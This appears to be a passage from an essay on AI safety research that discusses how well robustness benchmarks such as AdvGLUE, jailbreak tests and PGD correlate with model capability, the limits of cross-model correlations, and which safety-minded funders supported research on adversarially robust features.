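The unaltered GLUE tasks behind AdvGLUE had a 61.7% correlation with capability, slightly lower than AdvGLUE itself, so the alterations did little to make the benchmark measure anything besides capability. In contrast, more capable models tended to do somewhat worse on jailbreak tests and PGD. Ren and colleagues conclude that attacks adapted to a model's weaknesses measure something distinct from capability, while fixed sets of difficult examples mostly do not.

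The vision figures are harder to interpret because Ren and colleagues tested standard networks on ImageNet-A and adversarially trained ones under PGD. Some of the contrast between 97.9% and −41.8% could come from this difference in networks.

The PGD result also depends heavily on one source, since 57 of the 63 adversarially trained networks come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* and differ mainly in ε and architecture. The negative correlation therefore largely reflects the known trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

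The sign of the correlation between robustness and capability could depend on how capability is measured. The earlier section on transfer gave results for eight ResNet-50 networks from that paper, with ε from 0 to 5. Across these networks, the rank correlation between ε and ImageNet accuracy is −100%. Between ε and average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with frozen features, it is +98%, and for the ten other data sets it is about −80%. Capability would therefore appear to rise with robustness if measured by CIFAR transfer, but to fall if measured by accuracy on the other 11 data sets, including ImageNet.

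Even with a perfect measure of capability, a correlation across models does not show what effect a training method has. Suppose four language models of increasing size score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a capability test and 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a robustness test. The correlation is 100%, because larger models do better on both. A new training method then raises each model's robustness score by 20 points and lowers its capability score by 2. The correlation among the retrained models is still 100%, even though the method reduced capability. It would also be 100% if the method had raised both scores by the same amount in every model.

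The correlations are better suited to judging benchmarks, which is how Ren and colleagues use them. If a benchmark score rises with capability, scaling up models will probably improve it without any special safety research. To find out whether a method causes spillover, researchers need to train the same network with and without the method, using the same amount of computation each time, and compare the results on several measures of capability. Ren and colleagues recognise that holding the model fixed can separate a method's effect from general capability, but they do not trust this as a rule for benchmarks because later researchers often ignore such rules.

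### Funding from safety-minded donors

Donors concerned about risks from AI helped fund some of the research on robust features. The acknowledgements in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* list an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has supported much AI safety research, along with the US National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and Microsoft. Yin and colleagues' paper on Dual Adversarial Training acknowledges a Lightspeed grant, computing support from the chip maker AMD, and a Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship for one author. The Future of Life Institute offers this fellowship for research on existential risks from AI.

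Both papers explicitly aim to improve general performance, one in transfer learning and the other in image generation. *Fast AdvProp* is an even more direct example because it aims to achieve the accuracy gains from adversarial examples with less compute. Its acknowledgments list a US Navy research grant and a gift from Open Philanthropy to Cihang Xie, also the first author of the original AdvProp paper.

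These acknowledgements link safety-minded funders to research with possible capability benefits, but they do not show how much each funder paid, what the money was for, or whether the work would have happened without it. A fellowship usually supports a student across several projects, so the funder may not have chosen or approved any particular paper. Government agencies and technology companies also supported this research, possibly for other reasons.

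Knowing who funded a paper also doesn't tell us whether the paper advances capability. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship too, and he acknowledges it in the paper where he urges safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities.
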